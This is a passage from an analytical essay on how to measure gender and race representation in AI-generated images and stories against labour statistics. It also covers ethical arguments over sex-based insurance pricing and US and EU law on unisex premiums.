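Then there is chance. A batch of outputs is a sample of what the model would produce if it ran forever, and another batch would give a slightly different share. For a share *p* in *n* independent outputs, an approximate 95% interval is

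*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 30 women in 100 outputs, the square root is √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046, so the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. It includes the 33% from the labour statistics and excludes the 11% from the Fortune 500. An auditor could therefore say that women make up a larger share of this model's outputs than of the leaders of the largest US companies, but not that their share is smaller than in the labour statistics. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many outputs. With 300 women in 1,000 outputs, the interval narrows to about 27% to 33%.

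The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For a batch of 100 with no women, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the true share were exactly zero. But a model that draws women 3% of the time would produce such a batch about once in 20 tries (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Chance also inflates distances. If a model's true share is exactly 30%, the share in a batch of 100 will differ from 30% by almost 4 points on average, so a small distance is not evidence of bias.

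More outputs won't fix mistakes in labelling. For *Person-Centric Annotations*, two people labelled the same 648 images. Their agreement on race was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the software agreed with them about as well (0.64). The software never labelled a man as a woman or the reverse, although it sometimes chose a sex where people thought the picture was unclear. Comparisons by race should therefore have wider margins of error than comparisons by sex, and no sampling formula includes this extra margin.

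### Audits of image models

The first large audits appeared in 2023 and found big gaps. In Naik and Nushi's study, few occupations came close to US labour data. At the extremes, DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. Women ran 10.4% of the Fortune 500 that year, so DALL·E 2 drew too few women as chief executives even by the lower of the two US figures. It also drew no Black workers at all in 72% of the occupations. Search engines had done better in earlier research that Naik and Nushi cite, where an occupation with 50% women would have had about 45% women in its image search results.

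Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias* (2023), studied generated images for 146 occupations. They ran the images through a captioning program and counted how often the captions mentioned a woman or a man, rather than assigning a sex to each face. Among captions that mentioned either, women's share was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. The average in US labour data was 47%. A captioning program may make systematic errors, such as writing "man" for anyone in a hard hat, and Luccioni and colleagues don't treat its captions as the truth. A second program, which described each person's appearance in a word or short phrase, gave similar shares.

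More recent image models still lean towards men. Girrbach and colleagues tested two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They generated 200 images per prompt, discarded those that showed no recognisable man or woman, or both men and women, and compared the gender shares for 365 occupations with the bureau's figures. The models overstated men's share in 79% to 88% of the occupations where most workers are men, but overstated women's share in only 41% to 63% of those where most workers are women.

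These percentages reflect only the direction of each change, so an occupation that moves by one point counts as much as one that moves by 40. The researchers also describe bias as "reduced" whenever the majority's share falls. Bias would count as reduced for an occupation that is 60% women in reality and 10% women in the images, even though the images are more lopsided than the job. The finding about male-majority jobs doesn't have this problem and is the stronger of the two.

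### Language models that show too many women

Language models often overrepresent women instead. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* collected 75 story openings about people in each of 106 occupations from each of ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and inferred the main character's sex from the name. Women were typically between 65% and just over 80% of the characters. The models' average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the share in US labour statistics. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in five.

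The "same stereotypes" in the title refers to the order of the occupations. When the researchers ranked jobs from most female to most male, all ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings of how male each job seems than to the labour data. But the difference was often small. For example, GPT-4o's rank correlation was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour data. The ratings also come from a study published in 2003, so they may not reflect what people think now. The evidence that models overrepresent women is much stronger than the evidence that they follow stereotypes instead of statistics.

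*Generating the Modal Worker*, a larger audit presented at a conference in June 2026, shows why an average is not enough. It collected more than a million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same sex, GPT-4 made 99% of them the same sex, and Gemini 89%.

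The majority sex in the models' outputs usually matched the majority in the labour data. It differed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those 27 it switched from men to women. Women are 23% of US chefs in the labour data but were the majority of chefs in all four models' outputs. In Gemini's outputs, 85% of software developers were women, compared with 20% in reality. A model with errors like these can come close to the overall share of women in the labour force even if its share is wrong for nearly every occupation.

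The paper's separate estimates for each model are safer to quote than its pooled estimate of 6.1 points too few women. In the separate estimates, the share of women is above the labour data by 10.7 points for GPT-4, 9.1 for DeepSeek and 6.9 for Mistral, and below it only for Gemini, by 7.6. A plain average of those four would be 4.8 points above the labour data.

Overlapping categories can distort comparisons by race. Averaged over models and occupations, the models' share of white workers was 31 percentage points below the labour data and their share of Black workers was 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. These differences would sum to zero if both sets of shares added up to 100%. They sum to −11 because the bureau counts a white Hispanic cook in two categories, while the models gave fewer than 1% of profiles more than one label.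 The counting rules therefore account for part of the shortfall, probably mostly among white workers.

The researchers take the overlap as a sign that the models leave out people of mixed race, including about a third of cooks. That is doubtful, since the bureau can count a person as both Hispanic and white without counting them as mixed race. Other results, such as Gemini making 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, are too extreme for the overlap to explain.

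### Do models exaggerate, or do captions differ from prompts?

Bias amplification means that a model's outputs show a larger difference between groups than exists in the training data or in the world. Comparing outputs with the training data can give a different answer from comparing them with the world, and researchers disagree mainly about the comparison with training data.

Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification in Stable Diffusion as

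*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. For engineers, *G* was 10 and *T* was 25, so *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Over 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 images for each combination, the average was 12.57 points. On its face, the model had learned a difference and then made it bigger.

For engineers, though, *A* falls to zero when it is measured only against images whose captions, like the prompts, don't state a sex. Women were 10% of the engineers in those images, compared with 40% in images whose captions did state one.

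The researchers then applied this reasoning to all the occupations. Leaving out captions that specified a sex cut the average from 12.57 points to 8.66. Using the captions worded most like the prompts cut it to 6.76, and doing both cut it to 4.35. Wording can change who the picture is about. Many training captions with the word "president" referred to the heads of companies or sports organisations, while the model generated heads of state when the prompt said only "president".

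So about two thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing dissimilar texts. The rest ranged from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" one, depending on the prompt. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, very little amplification was left.

*Person-Centric Annotations* also points to the data as the main source. Its researchers counted how often men and women appeared in images whose captions contained particular words. A straight-line fit to those counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The rest could come from the models, the wording of prompts or patterns that a straight line misses.

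Whatever the captions were like, a user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, which is below the 15% or 16% that audits take from US labour statistics. The explanation matters to a developer who wants to change the outputs because it suggests looking at how captions mention sex as well as how many women the images show.

The formula measures distance from an even split, so an occupation that went from 25% women in the training images to 75% in the generated ones would score zero. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this by excluding occupations where the majority switches from one sex to the other. In an audit of recent language models, the same rule would exclude chefs and software developers, the occupations where the models' outputs are furthest from the labour data.

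## Whether an accurate group average may be applied to a person

People who agree on a base rate can still disagree about whether anyone should act on it. Insurers and their critics have argued about this for decades, often over whether to set prices by sex, and premiums make it easy to see who gains and who loses.

Suppose a car insurer covers 300 men and 300 women. In a typical year 10% of the men and 6% of the women make a claim, and each claim costs 5,000 euros. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, describes the actuarially fair premium as the probability of a loss times its expected size. That gives 0.10 × 5,000 = 500 euros for a man and 0.06 × 5,000 = 300 euros for a woman. A single premium for everyone would be 400 euros. If we ignore running costs and profit, either scheme brings in the 240,000 euros that the insurer expects to pay out.

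Under the common premium, each woman pays 100 euros more than her expected cost and each man pays 100 euros less than his, a transfer called a cross-subsidy. All insurance moves money from people who have no accident to people who do, but nobody knows in advance who will have one. The cross-subsidy is predictable because, on average, it moves money from the women to the men every year.

### Adverse selection

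Suppose 100 of the women decide that 400 euros is too much and leave. The remaining 300 men and 200 women have expected claims of 300 × 500 + 200 × 300 = 210,000 euros, but at 400 each they pay only 200,000. The insurer has to raise the premium to 420, which may drive out more women and force another increase. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the people most eager to buy at a given price tend to be those who will cost the insurer most.

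If every woman leaves, the premium reaches 500 euros, which is what the men would have paid under separate pricing. The common premium then saves the men nothing and leaves the women without cover. With many levels of risk instead of two, the lowest-risk remaining customers can keep leaving until hardly anyone is insured, which insurers call a death spiral.

Whether the first women leave depends on how much they value being insured. Pantin (2025), in the law review article *Premium Justice*, points out that people who dislike risk will pay more than their expected cost, so insurers can charge somewhat more than that without losing them. If each woman in the example would pay up to 50% more than her expected cost, her limit is 450 euros and nobody leaves at 400. If she would pay only 25% more, her limit is 375 and they all leave. A rival insurer that is free to charge women 300 euros will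 also attract them quickly. If the law imposes a common premium on every insurer and makes car insurance compulsory, women can leave only by giving up driving.

The evidence on adverse selection is mixed. Avraham (2018), in *Discrimination and insurance*, cites research on Harvard University's health plans, where a price rise for the most generous plan led members with lower medical costs to move to a cheaper one. He also cites a literature review that found that the size of the effect varies with the type of insurance and the characteristic involved. Pantin notes that full death spirals are surprisingly hard to find. Many customers renew out of habit or misjudge their own risk, so they stay in pools they would leave if they knew their risk and weighed it against the price.

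Adverse selection is therefore a good reason to let insurers sort customers somehow, at least in some markets, but a weaker reason to let them sort by sex. As Pantin argues, several crude classifications might each be enough to keep low-risk customers in the pool, and a regulator can't decide which to allow from the threat of a death spiral alone.

### The case for charging by group

Many defenders of separate premiums think such premiums are right whether or not the market needs them. The legal scholar Spencer Kimball, whom Pantin quotes, wanted insurers to measure the burden each policyholder brings and "charge exactly for it, no more and no less". On this view, the women in the example can legitimately complain about the common premium, because they pay for accidents they are less likely to have.

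In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (1990) examines a version of this argument that Clifford and Iuculano had used to defend HIV tests for insurance applicants. They held that insurers have a responsibility to set premiums that match each person's risk. Daniels replies that "actuarially fair" can mean either that a premium matches the risk, which is purely descriptive, or that it ought to, which is a moral claim. Moving from the description to the moral claim requires the extra premise that people are entitled to profit from any difference between them, including better health.

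Few people accept that premise in general. Daniels points out that Americans reject it for race and sex in hiring, and that most countries reject it for illness in their health systems. Pantin objects that other businesses often charge a flat rate even though some customers cost more to serve, and nobody thinks this wrongs the customers who cost less. For example, a letter to the next street usually needs the same stamp as one to a remote village. Anyone who thinks all customers must cover their own costs has to explain why that rule applies to insurance but not to postage.

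Another argument for separate premiums is that they avoid hidden transfers from low-risk people to high-risk people. A society that wants such transfers can tax and spend openly. Avraham observes that nobody asks a grocer to sell milk to minorities below cost, and suggests that governments might reimburse insurers for the cost of equal premiums. This is persuasive as an ideal, but governments may never enact the tax. Pantin, who prefers taxes, concedes that the case against risk-based prices is strong where regulating insurance is the only politically workable way to meet a basic need. Health insurance is the obvious example. Daniels thinks that justice requires access to health care because illness limits the kinds of lives a person can lead, and that healthy people should therefore share the cost.

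Pantin's own argument for separate premiums is more surprising, because it is based on equality. If people will pay up to 50% more than their expected cost, as assumed earlier, a man would pay up to 750 euros and a woman up to 450. At the common premium of 400, a man pays 350 euros less than his limit and a woman only 50 less. At separate premiums, the differences are 250 and 150, so the benefit of insurance is more evenly spread.

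The calculation is correct as long as people with higher risks are willing to pay more, but it counts only the gain from buying insurance. A man and a woman with equal incomes who both pay 400 euros for full cover have the same amount left. With separate premiums, the man has 200 euros less. Pantin accepts that the dispute is over whether to equalise the cost of insurance or the benefit from it. Someone who thinks the man's higher risk is bad luck has little reason to equalise the benefit.

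*Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* rejects the three main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust, but it defends only a limited right to price by risk. It finds that the usual defences of these premiums require giving insurers more freedom than most other businesses have.

### Whose risk is it?

The most familiar objection to group pricing is that the average is not true of the individual. The 500 euros in the example is an average over 300 men. The insurer needs only that average to balance its books, but it is far from obvious that any particular man costs the insurer 500 euros.

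The problem becomes clear when we separate reckless drivers from careful ones. Suppose reckless drivers of either sex have a 30% chance of making a claim and careful drivers a 5% chance. If 60 of the 300 men and 12 of the 300 women are reckless, the averages are still 10% for men and 6% for women. The table shows what each driver would pay, in euros, under three tariffs.

| Tariff | Careful man | Careful woman | Reckless man | Reckless woman |
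|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common premium | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| By sex | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| By driving style | 250 | 250 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Four fifths of the men are careful drivers with an expected cost of 250 euros each. Pricing by sex charges each of them 500 euros, which is further from his expected cost than the common premium is. Across all 600 drivers, pricing by sex reduces the average gap between premium and expected cost only from 264 euros to 248. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. A difference between two groups can be real and large even when group membership is a poor guide to most of the people in them.

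*Injustice by Generalization*, by the German law professor Erich Schanze, takes its title from the constitutional judge Gabriele Britz's idea that any statistical class does some injustice to the members who don't fit it. Schanze uses this idea to criticise the European ruling that imposed unisex insurance prices. He argues that a single price for both sexes is also a generalisation, since it treats every driver as the average driver, and that it does an injustice to careful women.

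The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, the best-known defender of generalisations, argues that nobody can make decisions without them. Even the price for careful drivers is an average over people who differ in eyesight, mileage and luck. If an insurer knew exactly who would crash, there would be no risk left to insure. Insurers therefore can't treat everyone purely as an individual, but that doesn't make every accurate generalisation acceptable. Avraham cites Schauer for the view that discrimination can be wrong even when it relies on a somewhat accurate stereotype.

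*Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020) follows debates among American accident insurers and finds that the idea of fitting premiums to "individual risks" developed slowly during the twentieth century. Insurers had earlier assumed that each person's risk was unknown and that they could measure only the pool's.

### Causes, choices and past injustice

The drivers in the example also show why people ask whether sex causes the risk or is only correlated with it. Recklessness causes the accidents in the example, and sex matters only because more of the men are reckless. Once the insurer knows how someone drives, also knowing their sex doesn't improve its prediction of their risk. The Actuaries Institute's *Achieving Fairness in Data-Driven Decision Making* defines actuarial fairness as charging people with the same level of risk the same price. By that definition, pricing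 by sex is unfair to the careful man, who pays 200 euros more than the careful woman for the same risk.

The practical argument for pricing car insurance by sex is that insurers can't see how a new customer drives, whereas sex is easy to record and hard to fake. Avraham reports that legal writers usually want a causal link between the characteristic and the risk, while actuaries often think correlation is enough. The actuaries' view has some merit when no better information exists, because refusing to use an imperfect predictor also disadvantages someone. Their case weakens as better predictors become available, although some of those, such as devices that track a car's movements, intrude more on the customer.

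Another objection is that nobody chooses their sex. Luck egalitarians, who accept inequalities that result from choice but not those that result from luck, seem bound to reject pricing by sex. But lack of choice can't fully explain why such pricing seems wrong. Nobody chooses their age, and most people accept that life insurance costs more for the old. Blindness is usually unchosen too, but it is a good reason not to let someone drive. People can change their religion, and the law still protects it. Avraham suggests that using age may seem more tolerable because everyone has a turn at being young and old. Most people don't have a turn at being each sex.

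It is also unclear which traits count as unchosen. In *Car Insurance and the Arbitrary Quality of Egalitarian Justice*, written for a British free-market think tank, Pennington notes that a taste for risk may itself come from genes or a macho upbringing. If so, reckless drivers could also say that they didn't choose their risk. Pennington considers this a reason to reject the whole approach, but it is better evidence that "unchosen" needs a limit, which the approach's defenders have found hard to draw.

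A ban on using unchosen factors in insurance pricing may not help the unlucky. Pantin imagines poor families in cheap houses beside land prone to wildfires, and rich families who have inherited mansions in a safe area. A ban would stop insurers from charging the poor more for the danger of fire, but also from charging them less for owning cheaper houses. Charging both sexes the same premiums likewise has mixed effects. It helps men in car insurance, where they have more accidents, and women in pensions, where they cost more because they live longer.

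A true difference between groups can also result from injustice. Avraham describes a minority neighbourhood where crime is high because the government has neglected it. An accurate price for burglary insurance would be higher there. He doubts that insurers should bear the cost of the government's neglect, which is a fair point about who should pay. But accurate prices can also make the original problem worse. Daniels cites redlining, the practice of refusing to insure whole districts. Nobody questioned that it helped insurers predict losses, at least roughly, but critics condemned it in the 1970s because they thought it contributed to the decline of those districts.

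Some accurate classifications are objectionable for what they express about people. In the 1980s one American insurer urged its agents to separate out applications from single men in jobs such as hairdressing, design and antique dealing, to guess who might be gay and therefore at risk of AIDS. Daniels calls this unacceptable even if the guesses were accurate, because it did serious harm to a group already facing heavy discrimination. The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when its message demeans people. Her test easily covers the insurer's practice but is less help with ordinary pricing by sex. Avraham leaves open whether charging women less for life insurance demeans anyone.

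The objections from injustice and demeaning treatment seem stronger than the objection that sex is unchosen, because they explain why race and sex cause more concern than age. They also lead to different conclusions in different cases. Avraham concludes that no single rule fits all insurance, and that fairness depends on the characteristic, the type of cover and whether the insurer raises the price or refuses to sell.

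### Accuracy doesn't pick out one price

All three tariffs in the table are accurate in the sense that people who pay a given premium cost that amount on average. Baumann and Loi (2023) defend a stricter criterion called sufficiency, which requires that men and women who pay the same premium also cost the same on average. The common premium of 400 euros fails this test because the men cost an average of 500 euros and the women 300. Pricing by sex and pricing by driving style both pass, but the careful man pays 500 euros under the first and 250 under the second.

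This is the reference class problem again. The same man belongs to the classes of men, careful drivers and people in his street, and each class may have a different true average.

The early history of life insurance shows how much the choice of mortality table can matter. A life annuity pays its holder a regular income until death, so its price depends on how long people live. *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, by Heras, Pradier and Teira, compares European mortality tables from 1662 onwards. Depending on the table, a 20-year-old could expect to live another 19 to 40 years, and the highest price for an annuity at that age was 60% above the lowest. The tables covered different populations and used different methods, and some served different purposes, such as estimating the population or the benefits of smallpox inoculation.

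British insurers adopted shared tables in the 1880s. According to a historian whom Heras and colleagues cite, these tables described certain kinds of healthy white men, and insurers charged everyone else extra.

Daniels shows that insurers don't try to find the most accurate price. Actuarial fairness might require them to discover every relevant risk, for example by funding genetic research, or to use all the information that already exists. He argues that in practice they use information when doing so is profitable. So customers "deserve" to benefit from whichever differences insurers find profitable to measure. Pantin replies that profit can explain where insurers stop seeking accuracy, but that this doesn't show that greater accuracy has no moral value. Pantin is right, but the reply gives a regulator no principle for choosing between two tariffs that are about equally accurate.

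### Testing the arguments on pictures and statistics

Adverse selection has no clear counterpart in image generation, because the users of an image model don't pay into a pool whose cost depends on who else is in it. If some users dislike seeing equal numbers of male and female engineers and switch to another product, the developer may lose customers, but the pictures don't become less accurate or more expensive for those who stay. The closest parallel would be a model that developers tune on its users' ratings, which could drift towards the tastes of those who remained, though nobody would be left without insurance as a result.

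Adverse selection is the one argument for group pricing that doesn't depend on a view about what people deserve. It is an important reason for matching the real world, but it doesn't apply to generated pictures, so a developer can choose a prescribed target for them without answering it. It applies fully if an insurer uses a language model to set premiums, because the output is then a price.

Kimball's principle doesn't easily apply to pictures either, since nobody pays a premium for them. The claim that women, as 16% of US engineers, are owed 16% of the pictures would be a new claim about fair representation and would need its own defence. Daniels's reply to the insurers does apply, because getting from "this mix matches the labour statistics" to "this mix is fair" takes a further premise, such as that viewers will treat the pictures as a survey of the profession.

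A version of the complaint about hidden transfers also applies to generated pictures. Drawing more women means drawing fewer men, so a prescribed mix always reduces some group's share. No money is transferred, but a user who takes the pictures to be descriptive may be misled. This is a reason to state which target a model uses, rather than to always use the real shares.

The objection that a group average may not be true of an individual has little force when the output is not about a particular real person. "Women are 16% of US engineers" describes a population and makes no claim about any one engineer. A generic picture of an engineer shows an invented person, who has no real sex for the model to get wrong.

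The objection applies fully when a model guesses the traits of a real person. Suppose users ask for help writing messages about actual engineers and don't mention their sex. If 16% of those engineers are women, a model that always writes "he" is right 84% of the time but wrong about every woman. Matching the base rate lowers overall accuracy, because a model that writes "she" at random in 16% of the messages is right only 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time, and it is still wrong about 84% of the women. A proportional target is therefore a bad rule for guessing about real engineers, though it is a reasonable option for a batch of invented ones.

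Schauer's defence is also weaker for model outputs than for insurance. An insurer has to quote some price, so it has to rely on some average. A language model can usually avoid this by writing "they", asking the user or leaving the matter out. An image generator usually can't avoid the choice, since a realistic portrait tends to look like a man or a woman, but a generic picture doesn't depict a real person who could be misdescribed. Models can therefore avoid most of the generalisations that would harm individuals. For example, a chatbot that assumed a user was gay because he mentioned being a hairdresser would be repeating an inference insurers made in the 1980s, even though it has no premium to set.

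Whether sex causes a difference or only correlates with it also matters mainly for guesses and decisions about individual people. A statistic about how many engineers are women can be true whatever the cause. The objection that nobody chooses their sex is also much weaker for pictures, because people aren't charged money when a model seldom draws their group.

Hellman's concern about demeaning messages may apply more strongly to pictures than to insurance premiums, because viewers see the pictures, while customers may never learn how an insurer set their price. If a model draws every cleaner as a member of one ethnic group, viewers can take offence whether or not most cleaners belong to that group. But a low share is not demeaning in itself. Showing 16% of engineers as women could express contempt in one setting and be an ordinary illustration in another, so this objection supports looking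 at how a model depicts people as well as how many from each group it depicts.

The objection from past injustice applies differently to pictures and statistics. If women are rare among engineers partly because employers kept them out, pictures that match today's share might make it look natural and help to preserve it, much as critics said redlining contributed to the decline of districts. Whether the pictures have this effect depends on how viewers respond. When a user asks for the statistic, the same objection favours giving the real number, because anyone who wants to show that women face barriers in engineering needs it as evidence.

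The problem of competing classifications applies to every kind of output. Women's share of chief executives, for example, depends on which chief executives are counted. A developer must specify that class to state a true statistic or set a descriptive target for pictures, and a guess about a particular chief executive changes with the class. A developer who says "we just match reality" still has to choose a class, just as an eighteenth-century annuity seller had to choose among mortality tables.

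Those sellers could instead stop looking for the one correct price. In 1767 a pension fund for widows opened in Hanover, with contributions based on a published mortality table. It recruited more than 5,000 couples. In the early 1780s a large group of them refused to keep paying because experts had told them the calculations were wrong. Heras and colleagues recount that jurists from Leipzig were not persuaded. The jurists reasoned that the contract depended on how long people would live, which nobody had known, and that the couples had accepted this uncertainty when they joined.

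*A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (2024), a later article by the same three researchers, defends a modern version of this view, in which a fair price is whatever the two parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. Applied to a model's outputs, the question would become which distribution developers and users would accept, rather than which one is accurate. But developers and users are usually not equally uncertain. A developer can generate 10,000 pictures of engineers and count the women, while a user who sees four pictures does not know the model's overall mix.

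## How courts and legislatures imposed unisex insurance prices

In the early 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women of the same age, length of service and salary qualified for the same monthly pension. Because women live longer on average, the department expected to pay them for more months, so it made them contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary, which left them with less take-home pay.

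Several of the women and their union sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Both sides accepted that women live longer than men. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that this could not justify the higher contributions, because the statute protects individuals rather than groups. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, and they would have paid extra throughout their careers with no extra benefit in retirement. He wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying a person it does not fit.

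The department replied that equal contributions would make the men subsidise the women. Stevens agreed that they would to some extent, but pointed out that such subsidies are common in group schemes. Unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones, and healthy workers for the medical bills of the sick. The department itself collected equal contributions from men and women for a death benefit, which by its own reasoning was unfair to the women, because the benefit is worth less to people who live longer.

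Stevens also compared sex with race. In 1973, life expectancy at birth in the United States was 72.2 years for white people and 65.9 for non-white people. If the accuracy of a group average were a legal defence, an employer could charge white workers more for their pensions, which Congress can hardly have meant to allow.

The department also claimed that it was charging for longevity, not sex. But its contribution rates divided employees strictly by sex, which is only a rough guide to longevity. Equal contributions with equal monthly pensions would track longevity much better, since people who live longer collect more. Adverse selection was not much of a threat either, because a man could leave the fund only by leaving his job.

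Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. An employer can measure whether a particular woman is tall enough for a job, but nobody can know in advance when she will die, so he thought relying on a sound average was the closest an employer could come to treating her as an individual. He was right about the limits of prediction, but the majority read Title VII to rule out some predictors even when nothing better is available.

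The ruling still let an employer consider how many of its workers were women when it estimated the total cost of a pension plan. The employer could also give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where insurers priced by sex. The Court refused to order refunds, partly because sudden changes in the rules could endanger pension funds.

### The annuities that Arizona chose

Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far the freedom to use the open market went. Arizona let its employees postpone part of their pay until retirement and then convert it into an annuity from one of several insurers the state had picked. All of these insurers paid women less per month than men who had saved the same amount. One of them treated a woman as if she were a man six years younger. None considered smoking, weight or medical history.

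Arizona argued that men and women received annuities of equal value. Suppose a man and a woman have each saved 180,000 dollars, and that men collect for an average of 15 years and women for 18. Ignoring interest, an insurer can pay the man 1,000 dollars a month and the woman 833, and expect to pay each of them 180,000 dollars in total. But those expected totals are equal only if the insurer predicts the woman's lifespan from her sex, which the Supreme Court had ruled out in *Manhart*. With equal numbers of men and women and a single mortality table for both, everyone would get about 909 dollars a month.

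A five-justice majority found that the plan broke the law. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that employers may not use sex-based tables "whether or not the tables reflect an accurate prediction" of how long women live as a class. He answered Burger's point about prediction by noting that an employer may not use race or sex as a proxy for job skills that are hard to test, even if the correlation is real.

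Marshall wrote that the judgment would not stop any insurance company from selling annuities priced by sex, because the case concerned only what an employer offered its staff. An employer could provide annuities on equal terms itself, find an insurer willing to do so, or offer none. Two insurers had already sold annuities on equal terms.

Arizona had chosen the last option after losing in a lower court. Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in his dissent that the state's employees would now have to take a taxed lump sum and buy an annuity privately, most likely at a price that depended on their sex. A woman could therefore win the case and still receive a lower monthly income than a man. This is a serious criticism of applying the rule only to employers, but it could equally support extending the rule to insurers.

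### American states go their own ways

Congress leaves most insurance regulation to the states, which have not agreed on pricing by sex. Some once required insurers to set different terms for men and women. Powell cited one such statute, then in force in California.

Montana went furthest towards unisex pricing. In 1983 its legislature banned pricing by sex or marital status in every type of insurance. Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz, in *Litigating Sex-Based Discrimination in Insurance*, report that the National Organization for Women expected the law to save a woman 8,000 dollars over her lifetime, while the industry expected it to cost her 16,000. A trade association of life insurers spent 400,000 dollars on advertisements against such laws, and a similar proposal in Congress stalled.

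Opponents of Montana's law tried repeatedly to repeal it. Insurance Journal (2009) reported during one attempt that a governor had vetoed an earlier one in the late 1980s, arguing that the state constitution forbids the discrimination the law banned. The legislature repealed the law in 2021 for products issued from 1 January 2022. In the Montana State Auditor's *House Bill 379* (2021), the insurance commissioner argued that the ban had raised women's premiums, particularly for life and car insurance, and that the new law would match prices more closely to risk.

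Consumers and women's groups challenged the repeal, with Sommers-Flanagan among their lawyers. They lost in the Montana First Judicial District Court's *Order* (2026) of 2 March. Because they had challenged the law as a whole, they had to prove it unconstitutional in every application. Montana's constitution forbids the state and private companies to discriminate by sex, but the clause doesn't mention marital status. Judge Mike Menahan therefore asked only whether pricing by marital status was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. He found that it was, so the challenge failed without a ruling on the argument about sex.

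The ruling left all of HB 379 in force, and the Montana State Auditor's *State Auditor James Brown successfully defends the constitutionality of HB 379* (2026) presents it as a victory for the entire law. But the judge did not decide that Montana's constitution permits insurers to price by sex, and doubt on that point was behind the veto in the 1980s.

His reasoning about risk was uneven. One insurer charged a single customer 6.17% more than a married one, and he counted this as evidence that single people are riskier. But that price difference was the practice under challenge, and it is poor evidence of what customers cost to insure. An actuary's statement was more useful because it cited a study in which single drivers cost more to cover for injury and property damage.

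Menahan also accepted that the state had an interest in "tying insurance premiums to individual risk factors". In its view, an insurer makes a price more individual by adding the customer's marital status to the calculation. Stevens had used "individual" in almost the opposite sense, since for him treating a woman as an individual meant not charging her according to the average for women.

The plaintiffs' lawyers, Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz, also overstate their case when they write that no reliable correlation exists between sex and insurable risk. The parties in *Manhart* agreed that sex correlates with length of life. The link between sex and risk is less clear in car insurance. After Montana's repeal, a consumer group checked four large insurers and found that two charged women more, one charged men more and one had made no change.

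California has moved towards unisex pricing one type of insurance at a time. A 2009 bill ended gender-based pricing in health insurance there before a federal law did so nationwide, according to Lake County News. The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) proposed removing gender from private car insurance rates, and the rule took effect on 1 January 2019. Dave Jones, the commissioner who issued it, said that rates should depend on "factors within a driver's control", according to the Escalon Times' *Gender Won’t Impact Auto Insurance Rates*. This argument from choice doesn't depend on whether the statistics are accurate.

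KQED's *What California's 'Nonbinary' Gender Designation Will Cost Teen Drivers* links the rule to a state law that lets people put a nonbinary gender on their driving licence, and reports that teenage girls lost their discount. Older women may have gained, since the Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (2019) cites studies in which women over 25 often paid more than otherwise identical men.

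Most of the other state bans on sex-based car premiums date from the 1970s and 1980s. Insurify's *How Gender Inequity Affects Car Insurance Costs (2024)* lists bans in California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, and a list from the Consumer Federation of America (2022) adds Maine. The Affordable Care Act made sex-neutral premiums the national standard for health insurance, and Montana's repeal preserves that rule. So in 2026 an American insurer may have to ignore a customer's sex when pricing health insurance but may be free to use it for the same person's life insurance.

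### The European directive and its exemption

The European Union began with insurance sold to the public. Council Directive 2004/113, which ministers from the member states adopted in December 2004, requires equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. It doesn't cover employment. Under Article 5(1), an insurer's use of sex in its calculations must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals in new contracts made after 21 December 2007.

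Article 5(2) then offered member states an exemption, which allowed proportionate differences under these conditions:

- The state had to decide to use the exemption before 21 December 2007.
- Sex had to be a determining factor in assessing the risk, according to relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data.
- The state had to inform the European Commission, the EU's executive, and make sure that someone collected the data, published them and updated them regularly.
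- The state had to review its decision five years later.

Under the directive's preamble, a state could not use the exemption if its law already required unisex prices. Article 5(3) prohibited differences in premiums based on the costs of pregnancy and maternity, even if the data were perfect.

The exemption became normal practice in some markets. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) report that every member state let life insurers use sex as a rating factor. For car insurance, they list 16 countries whose rules allowed it, eight whose rules did not, and three with no information.

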